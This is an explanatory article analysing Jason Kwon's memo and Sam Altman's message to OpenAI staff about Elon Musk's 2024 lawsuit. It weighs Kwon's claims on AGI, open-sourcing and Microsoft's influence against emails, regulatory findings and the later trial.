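# Jason Kwon's memo and Sam Altman's message to OpenAI staff about Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit

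## The lawsuit and what the two messages said

On 1 March 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent staff a memo disputing the claims in a lawsuit that Elon Musk had filed the day before. OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, helped found OpenAI and later fell out with its leaders. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a defendant in the suit, sent staff a message after Kwon's memo. Reporters at Axios, Bloomberg and CNBC saw the messages and quoted parts of them.

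### OpenAI before the lawsuit

Musk, Altman, the engineer Greg Brockman and others launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of humanity. AGI means AI that can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as people, though the exact definition is disputed. Musk and Altman co-chaired the board, and Musk paid many of the bills, including the rent on the first office. According to the text of the lawsuit, *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), he gave over $15 million in 2016, nearly $20 million in 2017 and more than $44 million in all by September 2020.

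Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI said at the time that Tesla was also recruiting AI talent and that his departure would prevent a conflict of interest. Musk has since said that he also disagreed with OpenAI's direction, according to the Associated Press report *Sam Altman is ‘perverting’ OpenAI’s mission, Elon Musk claims in lawsuit* (Chan, Beaty and O'Brien, 2024). In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm that could take investors' money, with the nonprofit's board still in charge. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and about $13 billion by the time of the suit, a figure from Bloomberg's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission* (2024). In September 2020 Microsoft also obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model. The licence excluded AGI, and the nonprofit's board was to decide when OpenAI had reached it.

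That board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees and investors protested, Microsoft pushed for his return, and within days he was back and most of the directors had left.

### What Musk alleged and what he asked for

Musk filed the complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 February 2024 against Altman, Brockman, the nonprofit and its affiliated companies. All its claims depend on what he calls the Founding Agreement, two promises he says Altman and Brockman made him in 2015. The first was that the laboratory would be a nonprofit developing AGI for humanity, not for shareholders. The second was that it would be open-source and would withhold technology only for safety, never for commercial advantage.

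Musk attached no contract of that name. He pieced the agreement together from OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, its launch announcement and a June 2015 email exchange in which Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world" and Musk answered "Agree on all". The certificate commits the nonprofit to seek to open-source its technology only "when applicable", which gives it considerable discretion. OpenAI denies that any such agreement existed, and its lawyers told the court that the suit was "frivolous" and "incoherent", as Fortune (2024) reported on 12 March.

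Musk alleged that the breach came in 2023. He said OpenAI licensed GPT-4, then its newest and strongest model, exclusively to Microsoft, kept the model's design secret, charged for its use, and let Microsoft join the nonprofit's board and take part in its decisions. He alleged that OpenAI had become a "de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, meaning that Microsoft controlled it in practice though not in law.

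Musk based five legal claims on this. The first, breach of contract, rested directly on the Founding Agreement. The second, promissory estoppel, was a fallback that lets a court enforce a promise someone relied on to their detriment, even without a contract. Musk also alleged breach of fiduciary duty, arguing that California law required OpenAI to spend his gifts on the purposes he gave them for, and unfair business practices, arguing that OpenAI had solicited donations under a false pretence. Finally, he sought an accounting, which would force OpenAI to disclose where the donated money and the technology it paid for had gone.

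Musk asked the court to make OpenAI continue publishing its research and technology, and to forbid it from using the nonprofit's assets for the financial benefit of Altman, Brockman, Microsoft or anyone else. He also asked for a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI, and for the same ruling on Q-star, an unreleased system then known only from press reports. The reason was Microsoft's licence, which did not cover AGI. A ruling that GPT-4 was AGI would have ended Microsoft's rights to the model without OpenAI's board having to make that decision. Musk also sought the return of money that OpenAI had received through the alleged practices, and damages, which he promised to give to charity.

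Lawyers who spoke to reporters that week were mostly doubtful about the case. Anupam Chander of Georgetown University told Chan and colleagues that the claims were unlikely to succeed, though winning might not be the point for Musk, who was putting his version of events on record. Dana Brakman Reiser of Brooklyn Law School questioned whether a donor may sue a charity's directors for straying from its mission, since other directors or a state's attorney general generally bring such suits. Andrew Stoltmann, a securities lawyer, told Bloomberg that courts generally don't enforce promises of this kind. Larry Hamermesh, a retired law professor, however, thought Musk had the right to sue because he was a party to the founding agreement, which is true only if such an agreement existed.

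The state court never decided the case because Musk withdrew it on 11 June 2024, a day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, according to D'Angelo's *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman*. CryptoSlate's *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against OpenAI* noted that he withdrew it without prejudice, which left him free to sue again. He later did so in federal court, and that case went to trial in Oakland in 2026.

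### Kwon's memo

Kwon was OpenAI's general counsel before he became chief strategy officer, according to Legal Dive. Stanford Law School's *Jason Kwon* lists legal affairs, policy and personnel among his responsibilities. He was still involved in the dispute in April 2026, when he wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware asking them to investigate Musk's conduct, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

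Kwon's memo told staff that OpenAI "categorically disagrees" with the suit, according to Bloomberg (Metz, 2024). Axios' *Memos* has the longest extracts. In them, Kwon singled out three of Musk's claims: that GPT-4 is an AGI, that open-sourcing OpenAI's technology "is the key to the mission", and that OpenAI is a de facto subsidiary of Microsoft. He wrote that all three "do not reflect the reality of our work or mission". He answered that GPT-4 can handle only small tasks within people's jobs, that selling broad access to the technology serves the mission best, and that OpenAI makes its own decisions and competes with Microsoft.

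Axios presents the middle item as a reply to the charge that OpenAI has abandoned its mission of benefiting humanity. Kwon himself makes a narrower claim, that open-sourcing is not the key to the mission. This is a dispute about means, and a reader could accept his answer and still think that OpenAI had once promised Musk to publish its code. None of the extracts addresses that promise. Kwon may have discussed the Founding Agreement in a passage that no reporter quoted, but in the published parts he defends what OpenAI does now without discussing what its founders agreed in 2015.

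CNBC's report, which NBC South Florida republished, has the fullest version of the passage on Musk's motives. Kwon wrote that the claims "may stem from Elon's regrets about not being involved with the company today", and that it was "deeply disappointing" to see Musk act against a company he had helped start. He added that Musk had at one point indicated that he needed "full initial control and majority equity" and had later suggested merging OpenAI with Tesla, but that the company had judged neither plan "right for the mission". OpenAI made the same argument publicly four days later in a blog post that used Musk's own emails (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024).

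Kwon used "may" to mark his statement about Musk's motive as a guess. CNBC quoted the sentence correctly in the body of its story, but the headline dropped the "may", the summary at the top changed it to "likely", and the opening line reported that OpenAI's executives had said outright that Musk was upset at no longer being part of the company. Bloomberg's headline was more careful, saying that OpenAI "suggests" Musk has regrets.

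### The government inquiries

Kwon's memo also updated staff on "inquiries from government agencies", which were unrelated to Musk. He wrote that the agencies had asked OpenAI for information after the events of the previous November, that this "matches what we'd expect given the circumstances", and that the company would comply in full. Axios and Metz both quote from this passage, but neither reports him naming an agency.

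Metz read it as an apparent reference to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator that polices what companies tell investors. The timing fits, because on 29 February, the day Musk sued, Bloomberg's *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says* (2024) relayed a Wall Street Journal story that the SEC was examining whether OpenAI had misled investors during the fight over Altman's job. The SEC had subpoenaed the company in December and was studying Altman's internal communications. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, but the law against misleading investors also covers private fundraising, as the Journal's text on OODA Loop, a news site, explains. Some of the Journal's sources called the investigation a predictable response to the old board's statement about Altman's candour, and Kwon told staff something similar. One of those sources said the SEC had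 not identified any particular statement by Altman as misleading.

Kwon referred to "agencies" in the plural, and it is less clear which ones he meant. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan had also taken an interest, according to TheWrap's *Regulators Probe Whether OpenAI CEO Shuffle Misled Investors*, and Bloomberg mentioned that European and several US authorities were looking into OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft.

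It is not publicly known whether or how the SEC investigation ended, and no charges or formal closure have been reported. The lack of reports proves little either way, because the SEC often closes investigations without accusing anyone. Fortune (2024) reported on 8 March, a week after the memo, that the board had declared Altman and Brockman "the right leaders for OpenAI" following a law firm's review of Altman's dismissal. That review was OpenAI's own inquiry and could not bind the SEC.

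In May 2026, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public, the attorneys general of ten states asked the SEC to apply "especially stringent scrutiny" to the company's filings. They cited what they called Altman's history of self-dealing, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO* reported that they also wanted more details of his 2023 removal. That request would have made little sense if the SEC had already published findings on the removal, so if the earlier investigation is over, it probably ended without a public account.

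### Altman's message

Much less of Altman's message has been published. Axios quoted two sentences: "It was never going to be a cakewalk" and "The attacks will keep coming." Without the surrounding text, the meaning of "it" is uncertain. Axios quotes the lines alongside Altman's acknowledgement that 2024 was shaping up to be a hard year for the company, so he probably meant OpenAI's work as a whole and not just the lawsuit. He also echoed Kwon's points.

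The more personal part of Altman's message comes from the other two reports. Metz wrote that Altman called Musk a hero of his and said he missed the person he had known, who competed with others by building better technology. The compliment was also a reproach, since Musk was by then raising money for a rival AI company, xAI, and had just filed his lawsuit. CNBC also reports that Altman called Musk a hero and missed the old Musk, and adds that he said the mission continues. Both outlets paraphrase, so Altman's exact words remain unknown.

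Altman had called Musk a hero in private before he used the word with his staff. In February 2023 he sent Musk a text, later in evidence at the federal trial, that said "you're my hero", thanked him for his help and told him how much his public attacks on OpenAI hurt. Musk replied that he had not meant to be hurtful and apologised, but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake", according to Fortune (2026).

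The outlets describe Altman's message differently. Axios calls it a follow-up message and Metz calls it a separate memo, while the CNBC story on NBC South Florida places Altman's words "in the memo", as though he and Kwon had written one document. There were probably two texts, since Axios and Bloomberg each saw both and distinguish them, and CNBC seems to have condensed its account. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman misses the old Elon Musk* also mentions a separate memo, but it drew on the Bloomberg and Axios stories and so adds no independent support. Metz's report, timed at 6:45 p.m. in New York on 1 March, describes both texts, so Altman had sent his by then.

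None of the three first-hand reports describes how the messages reached staff. Axios calls Kwon's text both a "memo" and an "email." The claim that Altman posted his message on Slack, the workplace chat service, is unconfirmed because no known first-hand report includes it.

No full text of either message has surfaced. The federal trial made much of OpenAI's internal correspondence public, and an index of the exhibits on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, includes a Slack announcement from the week of Altman's dismissal. It is unconfirmed whether the exhibits include the two messages of March 2024. OpenAI declined to comment on them at the time. Still, there is little reason to doubt the quotations, because they match almost word for word where the reports overlap. The one visible discrepancy is trivial. Bloomberg quotes Kwon as saying that AGI should benefit "all humanity", while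 CNBC quotes him as saying "all of humanity".

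## Kwon's answers on AGI, the mission and Microsoft

### Was GPT-4 an AGI?

The label mattered because Microsoft's licence excluded AGI. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's sole power to declare AGI as a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights. In the complaint, Musk predicted that directors friendly to Microsoft would keep putting the decision off, so that AGI, like "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*, would always be a day away. Microsoft reportedly came to worry that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

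Musk's evidence was GPT-4's exam results and a paper by Microsoft researchers. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam for American lawyers and in the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate-school applicants. It had also scored 77% on an exam for sommeliers. The Microsoft researchers thought it fair to call GPT-4 an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. The phrase "yet still incomplete" counts against Musk, since an incomplete AGI is presumably not yet an AGI.

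Musk and Kwon also defined AGI differently. Musk described it as "a machine having intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human". GPT-4 arguably fits that, and Kwon granted that it could solve small tasks in many jobs. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI more strictly, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Musk quoted nearly the same words from OpenAI's website, but he alleged only that GPT-4 beat people on "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks", which drops the requirement of autonomy and weakens "most" to "a wide variety". A model can pass the bar exam without being able to run a client's case for a year, and GPT-4 plainly fell short of the charter's definition.

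In the extracts Axios published, Kwon gave two reasons of his own why GPT-4 was not AGI. One was that people still did vastly more of the economy's work than GPT-4, a ratio he called "staggeringly high". This is weak evidence, because the ratio measures how much people use a model, not what it can do. Even a perfect AGI would have done almost none of the world's work on the day of its release, and GPT-4 had been on sale for less than a year. The ratio would be evidence against GPT-4 being AGI only if businesses had tried hard to hand whole jobs over to it and failed, and Kwon offered no evidence of that in the extracts.

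Kwon's other reason was better. He wrote that an AGI would be "a highly autonomous system capable enough to devise novel solutions to longstanding challenges", and that GPT-4 couldn't do that. His definition matches the charter on autonomy, but it replaces the charter's comparison to human workers with a test of originality. Most people would fail that test, and a brilliant but narrow system might pass it.

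OpenAI used more than one definition of AGI. An April 2024 copy of its *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Its contract with Microsoft reportedly used a financial test. Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) cites a report by The Information that, under the companies' 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) put OpenAI's 2024 revenue at about $3.5 billion in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

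If that report is right, a judge could have given Musk the ruling he requested, that GPT-4 was AGI in the ordinary sense, without taking the model out of Microsoft's licence. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged breach of contract* (2024) therefore seems right to have reported only that such a ruling could influence Microsoft's ability to use the model.

### The unit distance problem

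In May 2026 an OpenAI model passed the originality part of Kwon's test. It solved a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946, when he asked how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a rescaled grid that gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. As n grows, the fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

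OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that the model had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, it constructed arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton University then showed that δ can be 0.014. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, this gives roughly one percent more pairs each time the number of points doubles. The gain is small, but Erdős had conjectured that none was possible.

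The long-awaited solution was original. Erdős's grid comes from the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with richer number systems and moved to a still richer one at each step. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues single out the change of system at each step as new, though they trace several other ingredients to earlier work. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation".

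Autonomy is harder to judge. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the proof "in one shot", and people helped only with the presentation afterwards. But solving an assigned problem alone is a narrower kind of autonomy than doing a job. OpenAI's staff chose the collection of problems the model worked on, and outside mathematicians checked the answer.

The proof doesn't make GPT-4 an AGI, because it came from a different model three years after GPT-4's release. If anything, the result supports Kwon, because OpenAI called it the first time AI had solved a prominent open problem of this kind on its own, which means GPT-4 had not. But it also shows that his criterion can't define AGI by itself. A model could settle a famous question in geometry and still be unable to do most paid work, and OpenAI did not call the new model an AGI in its announcement.

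### Selling access and the mission

Kwon split OpenAI's mission into building AGI and making its impact "maximally positive", and argued that selling access served both. OpenAI sells access through products such as ChatGPT and through APIs, which let other companies' software send requests to a model. The business attracts capital, which pays for more computing power. Customers can use the technology without owning the hardware to run it. Because they never receive a copy of the model, OpenAI can refuse dangerous requests, ban users and tighten its rules later. It loses most of that control once anyone can download and alter the model.

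The point about capital is the easiest to support. In its March 2024 blog post, OpenAI (2024) disclosed that donors other than Musk had given the nonprofit more than $90 million, over twice what he gave. Its founders had concluded in 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year. Donations on that scale could not have covered this.

Yet Kwon also comes closest here to conceding Musk's charge. Musk alleged a promise that allowed OpenAI to keep technology secret for safety but not for commercial advantage, and Kwon put capital first and guardrails last. The need for money also doesn't fully explain the secrecy around GPT-4. In 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft and still published a paper detailed enough, according to Musk, for others to build similar models. With GPT-4 it withheld the architecture, the hardware and the training method. In the model's technical report, OpenAI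 gave "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as its reasons, so at least one was commercial. OpenAI had warned in its charter that it would publish less in future, but it mentioned only safety and security as reasons.

Musk had heard the idea even earlier. In January 2016, weeks after OpenAI's launch, someone outside the lab emailed him arguing that open-sourcing AI might make it more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk that the lab should "start being less open" as AI came closer. He explained that the name meant everyone would benefit from AI once it existed, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup".

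This exchange badly weakens any claim that OpenAI promised Musk to publish everything forever, since he agreed to the opposite before he had given most of his money. *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) went further and described him as having signed off on not open-sourcing AGI, but his one-word reply is weak support for that. The discussion was about safety, which the alleged agreement allowed for, and nobody in it proposed secrecy for profit. OpenAI's blog post also cut the quotation short, leaving out Sutskever's view that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term because it helped with recruitment.

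But Musk's position also has a weakness. If GPT-4 was AGI, as he alleged, OpenAI had reached the point at which Sutskever had told him it would share less.

Altman later moved somewhat closer to Musk's position on openness. In a Reddit Q&A in January 2025, he wrote that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it wasn't the company's highest priority. That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2 in 2019. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. OpenAI did not release the training data or its strongest models. Altman's remark is hard to reconcile with Kwon's confidence that APIs and products serve the mission "best", but it was about strategy and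 doesn't show that OpenAI broke a promise.

OpenAI may not have been entirely free to choose. After renegotiating its contract with Microsoft in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it was "now able to release open weight models" that met certain capability criteria. This suggests that the earlier contract restricted such releases. If it did, either Microsoft allowed the ones in August or the restriction didn't cover them. The CMA published the start of a sentence about the 2023 terms, "Neither Party can make OpenAI's models", and blacked out the rest.

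### Did Microsoft control OpenAI?

Kwon disputed the claim that OpenAI was a de facto subsidiary of Microsoft. He said that OpenAI decides "what to research and build, how to run the company" and who its products serve, and that it competes with Microsoft, for instance with ChatGPT for Enterprise against Copilot for Microsoft 365. Neither point rules out practical control, because parent companies often leave research and daily management to a subsidiary, and brands within one group often compete for the same customers. The competition was also weaker than it sounded, because Copilot ran on OpenAI's models and the two companies shared revenue from the technology, so each could earn something from the other's sales.

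The CMA conducted the most thorough outside examination of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, reviewing internal documents as well as contracts. UK merger law distinguishes between material influence over a company's policy, de facto control of that policy, and full legal control. Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence since 2019. In March 2025, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had not since gained de facto control, though it had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy.

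Much of the detail supports Kwon. OpenAI chose which models to develop and what research to pursue. In 2024, Microsoft had no right to appoint a director, and it had never used the right it held under the 2019 and 2021 agreements. The board seat that Musk objected to was a non-voting observer's seat, which Microsoft held only briefly.

When Kwon told staff that OpenAI decided how to run the company, OpenAI needed Microsoft's permission to use another cloud provider. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and held an exclusive licence to most of its technology. Until January 2025 it was also OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power, and the contract required OpenAI to host all its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

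The timing of the CMA's decision limits how far it vindicates the memo. The regulator relied particularly on changes after Kwon wrote that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing power. It judged the partnership as it stood in March 2025 and might have decided differently a year earlier. It also acknowledged that no "bright line" separates strong influence from control.

The events of November 2023 are the best test of Kwon's account of OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman without warning Microsoft, which the board of an obedient subsidiary would be unlikely to do. Musk attributed Altman's quick return to Microsoft's leverage, since Microsoft had paid only a fraction of a promised $10 billion and could have withheld the computing power OpenAI ran on.

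The 2026 trial revealed more about Microsoft's role. According to California Insider, by 18 November 2023, the day after Altman's dismissal, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers preparing papers for a new company for OpenAI's departing staff. Nadella testified that he offered them jobs because they were planning to quit en masse. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reported that Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, but denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. Musk's lawyer alleged that Nadella had also vetted new board members.

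The most striking quotation Musk uses is weaker evidence than these facts. During the crisis, Nadella said of OpenAI, "We are below them, above them, around them". He later testified that he had been telling customers they could count on Microsoft, according to The American Bazaar. That is plausible, because he was also saying that Microsoft could carry on if OpenAI disappeared. He was boasting that Microsoft didn't need OpenAI, which is different from running it, though a partner that can leave has bargaining power.

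Microsoft could not stop the board from dismissing Altman that week, but it could make the dismissal very hard to sustain by offering OpenAI's staff jobs. It therefore had less power over OpenAI than the phrase "de facto subsidiary" implies, but more than Kwon's description of a company that simply makes its own decisions suggests.

### How the partnership has changed since the memo

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent and stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it missed a year-end deadline, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse*. Microsoft received about 27% of the new corporation, worth roughly $135 billion. The nonprofit got 26% but kept control. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services,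 and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts.

The same deal weakened the AGI exclusion. An independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Some terms still depended on AGI, including the exclusivity of Microsoft's licence, revenue sharing and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods.

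Little of that survived the next revision. On 27 April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence was no longer exclusive and that OpenAI could serve customers through any cloud provider. Microsoft would stop sharing revenue with OpenAI, but OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts OpenAI's payments at 20% of revenue. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) agreed that it was. Only two months earlier, the companies had announced that the contract's definition of AGI was unchanged. AGI was also less prominent in the new principles Altman published in April than in the 2018 charter, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

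OpenAI had meanwhile found another large backer in Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion. OpenAI planned to use Amazon's chips for some of its work. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the arrangement but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft. Kwon's claim that OpenAI is independent is therefore easier to defend now than it was in March 2024.

Musk's worry about AGI is now better founded in one respect, because Microsoft's licence no longer excludes AGI. He went to court in 2024 to enforce that exclusion, but Microsoft may now use OpenAI's models until 2032 whether or not they are AGI. "Do you really want Microsoft controlling digital superintelligence?" he asked at the trial, as Quartz (2026) reported. Microsoft doesn't have that control, and its licence is no longer exclusive.

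## Whether regret explains the lawsuit

Kwon suggested in his memo that Musk sued because he regretted not being part of OpenAI, which had refused to give him control and later refused to merge with Tesla. OpenAI soon emphasized another explanation more, that Musk was suing to help xAI, the competitor he started in 2023. Musk says he was defending a charity whose managers had enriched themselves.

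Regret over losing OpenAI, competition with it and a sincere belief that it broke its promises could all have led Musk to sue. The events of 2017 and 2018 are easier to check than anyone's feelings about them, but much of the published record comes from OpenAI, which chose what to release while it was fighting Musk in court. Some of those documents still help his case.

### What Musk asked for in 2017

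In the summer of 2017 Musk and the other founders agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to raise money. On 13 September Musk emailed Sutskever a plan for its board. OpenAI (2024) published the email in December 2024. Musk would appoint four directors, and Brockman, Sutskever and Altman would hold three seats. "I would unequivocally have initial control of the company", he wrote, "but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to 12 members and probably 16, at which point he would have a quarter of the votes.

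Kwon's phrase "full initial control" is therefore fair, and he kept the important word "initial". OpenAI later dropped that word, writing in the timeline it published with the email that Musk had demanded "absolute control". That phrase comes from Brockman and Sutskever's objections, not from Musk's plan.

But they had a good reason to object. Under Musk's plan, a new director needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors. Any two of his four appointees could have blocked a newcomer, so he could have kept his majority for as long as he wanted by holding the board at seven. On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever told him they feared that he would keep absolute control as the company approached AGI, whatever his intentions at the time. They also pointed out that he insisted on being chief executive even though he said he hated the job.

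The evidence on shares also supports Kwon. Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, told Brockman on 4 September that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60%. DW (2026) reported Altman as saying that Musk later lowered his demand but still insisted on a majority. However, an index of the trial exhibits lists a share table that gave Musk 51.20% and attributes the proposal to Brockman and Sutskever. If that is right, they were once willing to give Musk the majority that Kwon later cited against him.

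Their email of 20 September makes this plausible. They wrote that they had been considering a final commitment only the day before, and that the prospect of making money within two or three years had kept them from pressing Musk on control. They also wrote that they didn't understand why Altman wanted the title of chief executive so much, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. The founders eventually judged Musk's terms wrong for the mission, as Kwon told staff, but they had come close to accepting them.

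Musk replied nine minutes later. He told them to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". In a second email he withdrew his earlier terms and said he was not giving an ultimatum to accept them.

This is some of the best evidence for Musk's own explanation. Years before OpenAI had a success for him to envy, he was objecting to his donations being used to build someone else's company. But his record on the nonprofit structure is mixed. In November 2015, before the launch, he told Altman it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary American company). Five days before his angry reply, his wealth manager had registered a for-profit company as OpenAI's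 proposed new form. According to notes of a call that month, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk wanted something "essentially philanthropic" that could be a company, and said the nonprofit "should still exist in some form".

Musk was evidently willing to have a for-profit OpenAI if he controlled it. That looks like self-interest, but he may also have thought his control would keep the company honest. His co-founders thought it was dangerous. The emails can't show who was right, because nobody tried the arrangement.

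### The Tesla proposal and Musk's departure

After the talks failed, Musk proposed making OpenAI part of Tesla, with an immediate budget of a billion dollars, according to OpenAI. OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla. Brockman and Sutskever had already objected in September that Tesla owed its shareholders the highest return possible, which might conflict with OpenAI's mission.

On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". OpenAI's timeline summarises this as a warning that it would fail unless it merged with Tesla, but the email named two ways forward and suggested perhaps doing both. One was a major expansion of OpenAI, which would have required far more donations and a stronger board, and the other was a major expansion of Tesla's AI work. But a day later Musk forwarded a suggestion that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash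 cow" and called it "exactly right". That exchange, which OpenAI published in its March 2024 blog post, confirms Kwon's claim about Tesla.

Musk said goodbye to the staff on 20 February. By OpenAI's account, he told them to pursue the path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla. That December, he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with Google, without a dramatic change, at "0%. Not 1%." He was badly wrong, and it would be natural for him to regret leaving.

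Yet OpenAI also says that it offered Musk shares several times over the years and that he declined. When it sent him its announcement of the for-profit arm in March 2019, it says, he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest. If Musk had regrets in 2024, they were more likely about influence or credit than about a missed investment.

Kwon was guessing at what was bothering Musk, and people close to the dispute had been unsure about that sixteen months before his memo. In October 2022, Musk sent OpenAI a complaint, and someone advising on the reply wrote that it was "unclear what the actual issue is here". The adviser suggested three possibilities: Musk owned no stock, OpenAI was still using the name he had originally funded, or he disagreed with its direction. The proposed reply acknowledged that the situation "feels bad" and offered him equity again.

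### Brockman's notes

Brockman's private notes of November 2017, which Musk obtained for the federal case, are the strongest evidence that regret is not the whole explanation for the lawsuit. Brockman and Sutskever wanted a for-profit company, but Musk wanted them to commit to the nonprofit, give him two more board seats, promise not to quit for a time and agree not to poach staff. Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". "B-corp" here means a public benefit corporation, the form OpenAI's business eventually took.

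Brockman also imagined the fight that would follow, writing that Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit without him. He thought it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit from him" and that converting it without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Elsewhere in the notes, he wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out".

OpenAI answered in January 2026 by publishing longer extracts. It said that Brockman was worrying about a promise he never made, since he and Sutskever did not accept Musk's terms, and that Musk and his staff knew the two preferred a for-profit. This explains the remark about a lie, which was conditional. The founders also decided against removing Musk and spent the next few months trying to raise donations, which helps OpenAI's case. The word "correctly" is harder to explain away, because Brockman thought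 Musk would have a point, even if he was describing a fight that had not happened yet.

Brockman also predicted Musk's complaint five years before ChatGPT came out, so envy of OpenAI's success can't have been its only source. Still, Brockman was worried about taking the nonprofit from Musk. That is a personal grievance, and it fits Kwon's account that Musk felt shut out at least as well as it fits Musk's claim that he was protecting a public charity.

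### How OpenAI's explanation changed

Kwon had offered regret only as a possible explanation. On 6 March 2024, a day after OpenAI's blog post, its lawyers made a much stronger claim in *Defendants’ Application for Complex Designation* (2024), which asked the state court to give the case special management. They told the court it was "the truth" that Musk had sued "to advance his own commercial interests". They still suggested regret when they described an enterprise that Musk had "abandoned, then watched succeed without him", but their main accusation was now rivalry.

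The lawyers also explained how the suit could help xAI. Musk wanted orders that would make OpenAI disclose its technology, and he could seek its confidential records through pretrial discovery. Unlike the memo's account, the rivalry explanation includes a concrete benefit to Musk from suing.

By January 2026 OpenAI was calling the litigation part of a "strategy of harassment" meant to slow it down and help xAI. At the trial, Altman and Brockman argued that Musk wanted to suppress competition and was bitter about failing to get control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Outside the jury's presence, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was warning of the dangers of a for-profit OpenAI while building a for-profit company "in the exact space".

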